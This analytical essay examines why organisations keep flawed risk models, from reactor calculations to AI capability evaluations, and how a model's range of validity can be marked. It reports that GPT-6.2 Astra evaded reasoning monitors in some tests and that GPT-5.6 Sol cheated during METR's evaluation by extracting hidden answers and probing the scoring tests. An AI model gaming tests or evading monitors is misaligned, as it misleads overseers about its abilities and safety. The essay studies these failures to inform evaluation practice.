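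Even specialists have trouble predicting how long a test will remain useful. AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Afterwards, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This rule is crude, but any organisation can apply it without testing a model.

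### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Some developers now add safeguards before they know whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included better security against theft of the model and measures to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

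OpenAI took a similar step for hacking in February 2026. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. As a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first launch at that level for cybersecurity. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, notes that Astra was on pause a month before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, classified the model as Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

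Acting on doubt reverses the burden of proof. Under an inability argument, a bad test can lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards. Under the precautionary rule, inconclusive tests lead to safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, L the expected loss if it does and nobody restrains it, e the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and c their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

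p × e × L > c.

If the loss from a severe harm would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss, they pay for themselves whenever the probability of the harm exceeds 0.2%. A set of proxy tasks can hardly show that the probability is lower than that, so it would be a mistake to wait for proof that the system can cause the harm.

"Cannot rule out" is nevertheless a poor threshold. Taken literally, it applies to every model, since no finite test rules anything out. The developer therefore decides how much doubt is enough, and a company in a hurry may convince itself that it has less doubt. A stated trigger, such as a score on a named test, would let outsiders check the decision. Unnecessary safeguards can also do harm, for example when a model refuses to help security staff repair their own systems. A developer may also lose interest in measuring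 an ability once the safeguards are in place, and then nobody knows how much depends on them. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by reaching a finding within about four weeks.

Both companies applied the rule by releasing models with more protection rather than withholding them. Such a release depends on a control argument, which needs its own evidence that the safeguards work. One possible safeguard is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. InfoQ reports a substantial decline in how well this monitoring works, citing Astra's system card. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical too, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that this model evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

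## Why the models were kept: the cases compared

In all six cases, people kept using a model after someone had shown that one of its assumptions was false. The cases differ in the direction of the model's error, who insists on the model, and whether an opponent can exploit the error.

| Model | Assumption that fails | Direction of error | Successor model | Who requires it | Can an opponent exploit the gap? |
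|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate handbook | Parts fail at a constant rate, and old data describe new parts | Both | Partial: physics of failure, where the mechanisms are known | Contracts that demand a single reliability figure | No, parts fail by chance |
| Reactor cooling calculation | The prescribed heat and cooling match a real accident | Overstates fuel temperature overall | Yes: realistic programs, an accepted option since 1988 | The NRC, as one of two options | No, the accident is not deliberate |
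| Random oracle | Attackers cannot use the hash function's code | Understates danger | Partial: covers three-message protocols | No law, only custom among cryptographers | Yes, if the attacker can choose the calculation |
| Small-change attacker | Attackers stay within a pixel budget | Understates what attackers do to images, overstates what they know | Candidate: projected displacement | Leaderboards and research custom | Yes, for example by cropping the picture |
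| Training-compute threshold | More training compute means more ability | Both | Candidate: benchmark scores, which exist only after training | EU and California law, and New York law from 2027 | Yes, for example by distillation |
| Inability argument | A system that fails proxy tasks lacks the ability | Understates danger | None; developers turn to safeguards instead | No law; developers choose it | Yes, with more attempts or better tools |

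Only the reactor calculation both has a complete replacement and errs mostly on the safe side. In the four cases where an opponent can exploit the model's errors, the model can understate the danger and has no complete replacement. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because engineers can measure how a pipe or a capacitor behaves and wait for better data, while an opponent changes methods once a better model appears.

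### Reasons that bear on safety and reasons that do not

A reason for keeping a model is relevant to safety if learning that the reason is true should change one's estimate of how much harm relying on the model could cause. Three of the reasons people gave meet this criterion.

One reason to keep a flawed model is that its error may be bounded. The NRC let plants keep a faulty formula after using better programs to check the reactor calculation's margin. No other case comes as close to a measured bound.

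One reason to keep a flawed model is that it may be conservative, meaning that it overstates the risk. The reactor calculation is conservative about cladding temperature. Defenders of the failure-rate handbook have claimed that it is conservative too, but military equipment failed up to 218 times sooner than predicted.

People may keep a failed model because no alternative is better supported. Cryptographers can give this reason for keeping the random oracle, since schemes that avoid it are often slower and sometimes have new weaknesses. Regulators can give it for using training compute, because they can't test an AI model before it exists. This reason supports preferring the old model to its alternatives, but it doesn't make the old model accurate, so people who keep it should leave a wider margin for error. For example, an AI developer whose AI model has failed a test can still add safeguards,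 even if no better test is available.

Other reasons for keeping a model fail the test. The handbook stays in use because of contract wording. Researchers keep the pixel budget at 8/255 partly so that scores from 2026 can be compared with scores from 2022. The cost of reapproval was a reason to keep the old reactor calculation, and ease of audit is a reason to keep the compute threshold.

These can be good reasons. Money saved on a new reactor analysis may pay for repairs, and a rule that inspectors can check is harder to cheat. Ease of audit also improves safety indirectly, because it reduces mistakes in applying the model, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the model itself. For example, a regulator can confirm that a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and still know little about what the system can do.

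A reason for keeping a model can also stop applying. There was a safety-related reason to keep the inability argument until AI systems passed the easier hacking tests. After that, its main appeal was that it was simple and familiar.

### Philosophers on useful falsehoods

People often cite the statistician George Box to justify keeping a false model. He wrote in 1979 that all models are wrong but some are useful, and gave the ideal gas law, PV = RT, as an example. No real gas obeys it exactly, because molecules take up space and attract one another, but it often closely approximates how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

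People quote Box's remark to excuse almost any model, but in *Science and Statistics* (1976) he also told scientists to look for what is importantly wrong and not to worry about mice when there are tigers about. His earlier paper *Non-Normality and Tests on Variances* (1953) gives an example, using statistical tests that assume data follow a bell curve. If the data have another shape, the usual test for comparing the averages of several groups still works reasonably well, but the standard test of whether the groups are equally spread out can go badly wrong. The harm done by a false assumption therefore depends on the calculation. The old reactor source term is similarly uneven, since it overstates how fast iodine escapes but understates the amount of caesium thirtyfold.

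The philosopher Michael Weisberg asked what modellers are trying to do when they falsify something. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes these practices:

- In Galilean idealisation, modellers distort a system so that they can do the calculation at all, and expect to remove the distortion as computers and methods improve.
- In minimalist idealisation, they include only the few factors that produce the effect they want to explain, and have no plan to put the rest back.
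- In multiple-models idealisation, they build several models with incompatible assumptions, because no single model serves every purpose best.

Each practice has different implications for how long the model should stay in use. A Galilean idealisation ought to be temporary. The reactor calculation started as one in 1974, but the NRC kept the old method as an option after better programs arrived, so this now looks more like the use of multiple models. Researchers who defend the small-change attacker as a "toy" problem are making a minimalist argument, under which the model need not be replaced. That defence fails if an omitted factor matters. The random oracle omits the hash function's code, and although this made no known difference to ordinary signatures, the attackers of 2025 used that code.

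In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that some falsehoods, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", contribute to understanding and are not merely tolerable stand-ins for a truth that scientists have yet to find. An ideal gas, for example, displays a relationship that real gases share but that their complications make harder to see. Elgin requires that the model's departure from the truth be negligible for the purpose at hand.

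Box had statistical results about particular tests, while Weisberg and Elgin argue mainly from examples of successful science. None set out to measure organisations' reasons for keeping models, and their accounts are best at explaining why keeping one might be justified. Their standard examples also come from nature, where no opponent looks for a model's errors.

### Safety clutter

Researchers in safety science started from the observation that organisations do a great deal of safety work that makes nobody safer. Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, credits Drew Rae and his colleagues with coining the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not help to make the work safe. Clutter builds up when organisations duplicate an activity, extend it to jobs that never needed it, or specify it in too much detail,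 and adding such work is easier than removing it.

Later research on construction sites found safety clutter that closely resembles a failed model. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), some practices rested on assumptions that the evidence did not support, such as the assumption that the total rate of recordable injuries reliably indicates the risk of serious injury. Recordable injuries include many cuts and sprains, so a firm that relies on the rate assumes that minor and serious accidents rise and fall together. Other practices had outlived their original context. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that was still in force although it no longer matched how people worked.

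The research also helps explain why nobody removes useless rules and forms. After a serious accident, companies often imposed broad requirements well beyond the kind of work where the accident had happened, and then kept them. This is probably partly because managers may be blamed for the next accident if they delete a rule, but not for keeping a useless form.

Clutter is hard to identify, though. A precaution against a rare disaster will look useless on nearly every working day, so the people who carry it out may be wrong to think it does nothing. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) argue that such work is primarily a performance, but they do not treat all of it as waste. They say it may help to prevent injuries and also serves other purposes.

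### Analysis that cannot reveal a problem

Some safety work is worse than useless because it creates false confidence. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for an activity that makes people more confident in safety than its findings about real problems justify. They looked for it in four well-documented cases: the battery failures on Boeing's 787, the Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the deaths of workers in an Australian home insulation programme.

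For each case, they listed the safety activities mentioned in official reports and related documents. They then removed any activity that was never performed, raised awareness of the danger, was not intended as a source of information, or had no connection with the accident. They classified the remaining activities as probative blindness.

In the case of the Boeing 787, the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through one cell in November 2006 to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the fault would not spread to other cells. Other companies built their risk calculations on the result. The final assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, the chance of such an event in 52,000 flight hours would be at most about five in a million. The actual fleet had two serious battery failures in its first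 52,000 hours. Boeing and the aviation regulator had both reviewed the analysis without finding the problem, and their reviews made the figure look better supported.

In the Columbia accident, a simplified model correctly indicated danger, but engineers discounted its result. A large piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch in January 2003, and the engineers estimated the damage with a tool called Crater. It had not been designed for such a strike, but it indicated dangerous damage. The engineers believed that Crater tended to overestimate damage, so they used their judgement to reduce the estimate and concluded that the damage was acceptable. They were not very confident and asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed the request on. Their doubts were mentioned less as the result was passed up to the mission's managers, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

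A conservative model therefore protects people only if its users act on the results. Once users believe the results are exaggerated, they can use that belief to dismiss any result they dislike, including a correct one. The NRC prevents this by prescribing the assumptions and the temperature limit together, so an analyst cannot subtract a few hundred degrees on the grounds that the calculated temperature is known to be too high.

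Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to such blindness. Several resemble the non-safety reasons for keeping a model. For example, people may shift their attention from safety to compliance, or find it hard to respond to a problem because certification is too far along. On Deepwater Horizon, a team that could have run another kind of test on the cement was waiting on the rig, but it flew back to shore because a decision tree drawn up in advance did not call for the extra test.

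The evidence that the phenomenon exists is stronger than the evidence for its proposed causes. Rae and Alexander chose major failures already known to involve mistaken beliefs about safety, and they call their causal claims cautious hypotheses. Without comparable projects that ended well, nobody can tell whether a focus on compliance makes accidents more likely or is common in all projects. They also counted an activity as blind if it left beliefs unchanged, but a sound test of a safe system does the same, so the method works only in hindsight.

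### Where the explanations conflict

Philosophers and safety researchers would explain the continued use of these models differently. Suppose an engineer uses the old handbook to show that a satellite will probably last ten years. On Elgin's account, the question is whether the handbook is close enough to the truth for the engineer's purpose. Rae and Provan would ask what that purpose is. The engineer may mainly want to show a buyer that the company has done its duty, and the handbook is true enough for that even if its figures are wrong by a factor of 100.

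The sources also disagree about what long use shows. Box counts it in a model's favour that people find it useful. Research on clutter treats long use as weak evidence of usefulness, because bad practices survive too. This objection mostly does not apply to Halevi's defence of the random oracle, because cryptographers gain by finding failures, whereas a contractor who finds that the handbook is too optimistic may lose the contract.

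One way to decide between the explanations in a particular case is to ask what would happen if the model produced an unwelcome result. If a plant would reduce its power or a company would delay a release, people are using the model to make decisions, and the philosophers' questions about its accuracy apply. If the analyst would change the inputs until the result improved, a more accurate model would make little difference. Most organisations are probably somewhere in between, and the same calculation can change a design one year and be filed without any effect the next.

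### A disputed model: radiation at low doses

Each of the six models has an assumption known to be false. The linear no-threshold model of radiation risk is a harder test for the sorting of reasons why models were kept, because scientists still disagree about whether its main assumption fails. In this model, a radiation dose D adds a cancer risk of kD, where k is a constant, so halving the dose halves the added risk, and only a dose of zero adds none. The model also implies that giving 10 millirem (mrem) each to 1,000 people causes as many cancers, on average, as giving 1,000 mrem each to ten people.

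Nobody seriously disputes that high doses of radiation cause cancer, but at low doses the effect is too small to distinguish from cancers with other causes. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports the NRC's estimate that 100 mrem a year, the American limit for the public, would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would have to follow about 206,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people until they died. For a dose of 25 mrem a year, each group would need about 3.3 million people. The two groups would also have to be alike in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer.

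Supporters of the model point out that cancers among atomic bomb survivors rise in proportion to dose down to about 10 rad (for gamma rays, roughly 10 rem, or 100 times the annual public limit). Below that, the data cannot show whether this relationship holds. Studies of nuclear workers also suggest that low doses raise the risk. A threshold would probably exist only if cells repaired all the damage from small doses, which NRC staff judged unlikely in 2012. A 2020 analysis concluded that any threshold is no higher than 1 rem.

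Critics reply that a straight line drawn from high doses ignores how cells repair DNA and may adapt to small doses. The risk per unit of dose could therefore be lower at the bottom of the range, or even zero. Some claim that low doses are beneficial, an effect called hormesis. The NRC received three petitions in 2015 that relied partly on this claim, and rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for applying hormesis to radiation protection. The model could also underestimate the risk. Libby McClure, an epidemiologist whom Pappas interviewed, argues that researchers have understudied and underestimated the effects on the public, so even the common description of the model as conservative is disputed.

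The May 2025 presidential order that set off the revision of reactor rules also told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, a plant must stay within the dose limits and make reasonable efforts to go lower. The order asked the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. For cancer, such limits would have required a dose below which radiation does no harm.

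The NRC answered in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for regulatory use. It therefore kept the linear model as a "partial basis" for its rules but proposed to remove ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). In its view, companies and inspectors had neglected the word "reasonably" and pursued ever smaller doses with no clear stopping point.

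The NRC's main reason for keeping the model relates to safety: no better alternative has support. However, the NRC can't claim a measured bound on the model's error at low doses. Keeping the model also has a legal advantage unrelated to its accuracy. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), it makes the rule "more legally durable" because the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

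The reasons for dropping ALARA are mostly cost, clarity and consistent enforcement. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. The agency also says that excessive caution may harm society by holding back nuclear power. That would be a safety argument if the alternatives to nuclear power are more dangerous. But the agency estimates that the whole rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year.

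In place of ALARA, the NRC proposes a "graded approach", in which duties increase with the dose. According to Mondaq's summary of the thresholds, workers who may receive more than 100 mrem a year need training, and a plant must monitor individual doses above 500 mrem. A plant would not have to analyse doses to the public below 25 mrem a year. At or above that level, it could compare the cost of a protective measure with its benefit, for instance by valuing each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or the same total spread over several people.

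This method of pricing doses relies on the linear model, which makes the 25 mrem floor hard to defend on scientific grounds. Suppose a filter would reduce the dose to 1,000 neighbours by 10 mrem a year, or 10 person-rem in total. If their dose falls from 40 to 30 mrem, the filter is worth up to $52,000 a year. If it falls from 20 to 10 mrem, the linear model predicts the same number of cancers avoided, but the plant does not have to consider the filter.

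A floor can still make sense because the analysis costs money. If 100 people each receive 24 mrem a year, removing the whole dose is worth about $12,500 a year, perhaps less than the analysis would cost. For 100,000 people, removing it is worth about $12.5 million a year. A floor set per person, regardless of population, therefore suits a remote site better than a crowded one.

Experts disagree about what plants would do without ALARA. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, welcomes definite numbers because people disagree about what is "reasonable". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA, though imperfect, has kept exposures very low. Without it, he said, companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that keep them low. The industry's trade association says in ABC News' *As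 Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) that plants will keep reducing doses anyway. The NRC adds that work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

The effect may differ between workers and neighbours. A plant loses time and money when workers receive high doses, but it may lose neither when people outside the fence receive a slightly higher dose. Under ALARA, plants aim to keep the dose from radioactive wastewater to 3 mrem a year or less, while Pappas reports that the new rule would require action only at 25 mrem. The annual limits would stay at 100 mrem for the public and 5 rem for workers, although a plant could plan for a worker to receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years did not exceed 25 rem.

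The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 31 December 2026 as the planned date for the NRC's final rule. The NRC did not appear to have published the rule by 4 December.

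## How a model's range of validity can be marked

Physicists can use relativity to calculate the error in Newtonian mechanics, but few simplified models have a successor that serves this purpose as well. Chemists, space engineers, makers of driverless cars and military planners have developed other ways to mark where a model stops being trustworthy, and some of these methods also suit threat and capability models.

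### Measuring the distance from known cases

Regulators have more chemicals to assess than laboratories can test, so they also accept predictions from statistical models. These models predict a toxic effect from descriptors, which are numbers such as a molecule's mass or how readily it dissolves in fat. OECD member countries agreed on principles for validating the models in November 2004 (OECD, 2023). The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2007) gives detailed advice. One of the principles is that a model needs a defined applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable.

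For a model that fits a linear equation, chemists often draw the boundary with a quantity called leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row for each chemical used to build the model, and x is the same kind of row for the new chemical, written as a column. Each row contains a 1 followed by the chemical's descriptors. The leverage h measures how far the new chemical lies from the centre of the old ones, allowing for how the descriptors vary together. With n chemicals and p descriptors, the old chemicals have an average leverage of (p + 1)/n. The usual warning limit is three times the average, or 3(p + 1)/n. For 60 chemicals and 3 descriptors, the limit is 0.2.

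Suppose that the descriptors are fat solubility, mass and polarity. Among the 60 chemicals, heavier molecules tend to dissolve better in fat, with a correlation of 0.8, while polarity is unrelated to either. If a, b and c are the new chemical's three values, measured in standard deviations from the average, the formula becomes

h = 1/60 + (1/59) × [(a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36 + c²].

A new chemical is 1.5 standard deviations above average in fat solubility, 1.5 below average in mass and 0.5 above average in polarity. Its leverage is 0.40, twice the limit of 0.20, so it is outside the domain. None of its values is unusual by itself, but light molecules that dissolve so well in fat are rare among the 60 chemicals. A molecule with the same solubility and polarity but a mass 1.5 standard deviations above average has a leverage of only 0.06, so it is inside the domain.

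Under the international guideline ICH M7, drug companies use applicability domains when they check whether impurities in medicines could damage DNA. A chemical whose result falls outside the domain may need further review or other evidence, according to Instem, which sells software for these assessments.

Leverage depends only on the chosen descriptors. A molecule with ordinary mass, solubility and polarity may carry a reactive group that none of the 60 chemicals had, in which case its leverage would be low but the prediction could still be badly wrong. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* reports that predictions often disagree with experiments even though modellers have widely adopted the OECD's principles, and that the applicability domain is among the hardest of those principles to get right.

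### Stating the permitted use

Engineers estimated the damage to the space shuttle Columbia with a program called Crater, which they used far outside the range of its test data. Engineers wrote Crater during the Apollo programme for the impacts of tiny meteoroids, and adapted it to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles between 1979 and 1985. The test data came from pieces of about 3 cubic inches. In 2003, engineers applied the program to a piece of foam with an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times as large.

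NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the response to the Columbia accident, has separate terms for these conditions. A model's limits are the widest range of inputs for which it works at all. Its domain of validation is the range in which its results compare well with real data or another trusted reference. A user can extrapolate beyond the domain of validation but stay within the limits, as the engineers did with Crater. The standard also defines a permissible use, the purpose for which the organisation formally allows the model. Anyone who wants to use the model for a new purpose has to propose that use, and the model must be assessed to determine whether it is good enough.

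NASA-STD-7009B has 43 requirements and grades the evidence for a model from Level 0 (insufficient) to Level 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, Level 4 validation means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. Under an earlier NASA text, any violation of a model's limits was to be apparent to the people making the decision. Each discipline chooses its own methods for meeting the standard, and NASA (2026) has published a handbook of suggested ones.

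Makers of medical devices use a similar idea called the context of use, a statement of what question a model will help to answer and what part it will play in the answer. It is central to V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and to guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2023. After stating the context of use, the company rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The company needs stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

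In 2019, Tina Morrison of the FDA and her colleagues published a worked example about a computer model that predicts how many red blood cells a blood pump will destroy. The model needs less evidence behind it if surgeons use the pump for a few hours during a heart operation than if the pump has to support a failing heart for much longer. The equations are the same in both cases, so the right standard of evidence depends on how the pump will be used, not just on the model.

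### Watching the assumptions in use

A blood pump's maker can fix the context of use in advance, but a driverless car can within minutes leave the conditions it was designed for, so its developer defines an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the system is supposed to work. In September 2021, for example, California let the company Cruise deploy driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and in no worse than light rain or fog. A car can check most of these conditions itself and stop if one no longer holds.

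Staying inside the domain does not guarantee safety. In October 2023, after California had relaxed the restrictions, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, misclassified the collision, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The road, hour and weather were all permitted, but the domain's limits did not cover a person lying under the car, which no map or weather sensor could have detected.

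UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products, adds a check on results. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has a defeater, whatever the cause. Suppose a company claims that its cars brake hard for no reason at most once per 100,000 kilometres. If its fleet drives 200,000 kilometres a week, it should expect an average of at most two such events a week. If the true rate equals the claimed rate and the events are independent, six or more would occur in fewer than 2% of weeks, so a threshold of six would produce about one false alarm a year. A lower threshold would reveal a real problem sooner but also waste more of the engineers' time on false alarms.

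An indicator like this can reveal a failure that nobody predicted, which leverage and weather limits can't. It works only if the failures are frequent and mild enough to count, such as needless stops, where a company can learn from hundreds of cases. It doesn't work for deaths, because a company can't wait for a statistically convincing number of them.

### Looking for signs that an assumption will fail

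James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army late in the Cold War. They applied it to Army 21, the Army's long-range concept for how it would fight. Dewar set out the method in a 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners work through five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan depends.
2. Find those that plausible events could break within the life of the plan.
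3. For each of these, choose signposts, meaning events or thresholds that would show the assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The British bank whose cash machines trusted the encrypted PIN on a customer's card could have used these steps. It assumed that the PIN and the account number on a card belonged together. That assumption could fail if criminals obtained card encoders, so signposts might have been the sale of encoders to the public or a rise in disputed overnight withdrawals. As a shaping action, the bank could have combined the account number with the PIN before encryption, so that changing one made the other invalid. As a hedge, it could have prepared to check every transaction online.

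Signposts suit threat models because they can be events outside the system. A performance indicator on the cash machines would have shown nothing until someone stole money, but sales of card encoders might have given some warning. However, planners can choose signposts only for assumptions they have noticed. Nobody noticed the flaw in Denning and Sacco's key distribution protocol for twelve years, so nobody could have chosen a signpost for it during that time.

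### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

AI researchers have at least one capability measure with a published upper limit. The research group METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task. It then fits a curve for the probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t, which can be written as

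p = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵇ).

H is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour one. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

To estimate a model's time horizon, H, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly everything, a curve with a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one with a horizon of 200 hours. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with measured human times for only five and estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours,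 with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

By February, METR (2026) thought its tasks had little use left as a test. The results had also come to depend more on how they were analysed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' horizons by less. On 8 May, it added a notice to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

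A ceiling in hours does not cover cheating. In METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), the estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for scoring.

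| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | more than 270 | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. No way of scoring the cheating attempts is obviously correct. A model that breaks into its own test has shown skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure, and it might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

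The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below the 16-hour ceiling, so a reader who checked only that limit would have accepted it. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Using other evidence is reasonable once a measure is outside its valid range, but it makes this conclusion depend partly on the developer's own evidence.

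METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the group's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One task required models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The 16-hour limit applies to the older tasks, so the longer ones should raise it, at least until models can do those as well.

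Two outside analyses of the older data suggest that the measure is also uneven below its ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose as human time increased from two to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The chart is therefore more reliable for judging how fast models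 are improving than for judging what one model can do.

The kind of task matters as well as its length. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time on OpenAI's own work is therefore a few hours at most, well below the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's test.

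In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons people infer from a general capability index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His criticism applies more to those inferences than to METR, which already warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster.

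One of the charts that Naam reproduces converts scores on Anthropic's capability index into an estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is above the range that METR's tasks could measure directly, but the chart omits the warning that METR attaches to such numbers.

### Attackers inside the boundary

Most of these markings rest on the idea that a model is more reliable close to the cases used to build or test it. This often holds for natural phenomena, but an attacker can look for places inside the boundary where the model is wrong. In the chemical example, if the three descriptors were unrelated, a molecule could be 3.2 standard deviations from the average on one of them and still pass the leverage test. Someone trying to get a poison past the screen could try thousands of molecules inside the boundary and keep the one with the most reassuring prediction.

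The altered pictures that fool image classifiers are another example, since they differ from ordinary photographs by only a few levels per pixel. A program that rejected unusual pictures by measuring their distance from known ones pixel by pixel would let them through. A distance check can still stop careless attackers, and it may force others to work harder. But a security team should not count a low distance as evidence that an input is safe unless people who knew about the check have tried and failed to defeat it.

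Marking the range also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. The Columbia engineers noted on a slide that the foam was far outside the test data, and gave both volumes. But the note was at the bottom of the slide, below a title that suggested the tiles had a margin of safety, and no rule required anyone who saw it to stop. Contractors likewise keep relying on the failure-rate handbook despite its note that it is for guidance only. A useful marking therefore includes the threshold, who checks it, and what happens when they find it has been crossed.

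The record below combines the methods for one threat model, using an invented company and figures. The company is an online marketplace that uses an image classifier to block photographs of illegal weapons. The last check examines what got past the classifier rather than how sellers behave, so it can also catch tricks the company didn't anticipate.

| Part of the record | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
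| Threat model | A seller without a copy of the classifier crops, edits or retakes a photograph until the site accepts it. |
| Permitted use | Deciding which new listings staff must see before publication. |
| Excluded use | Showing that the site contains no weapons, or screening video. |
| Evidence | Ten hired testers, who knew how the filter worked, spent a week trying to pass 400 photographs. They succeeded with 14. |
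| Assumption 1 | Sellers have no copy of the classifier. Signpost: a copy, or a tool that claims to defeat the filter, appears online. |
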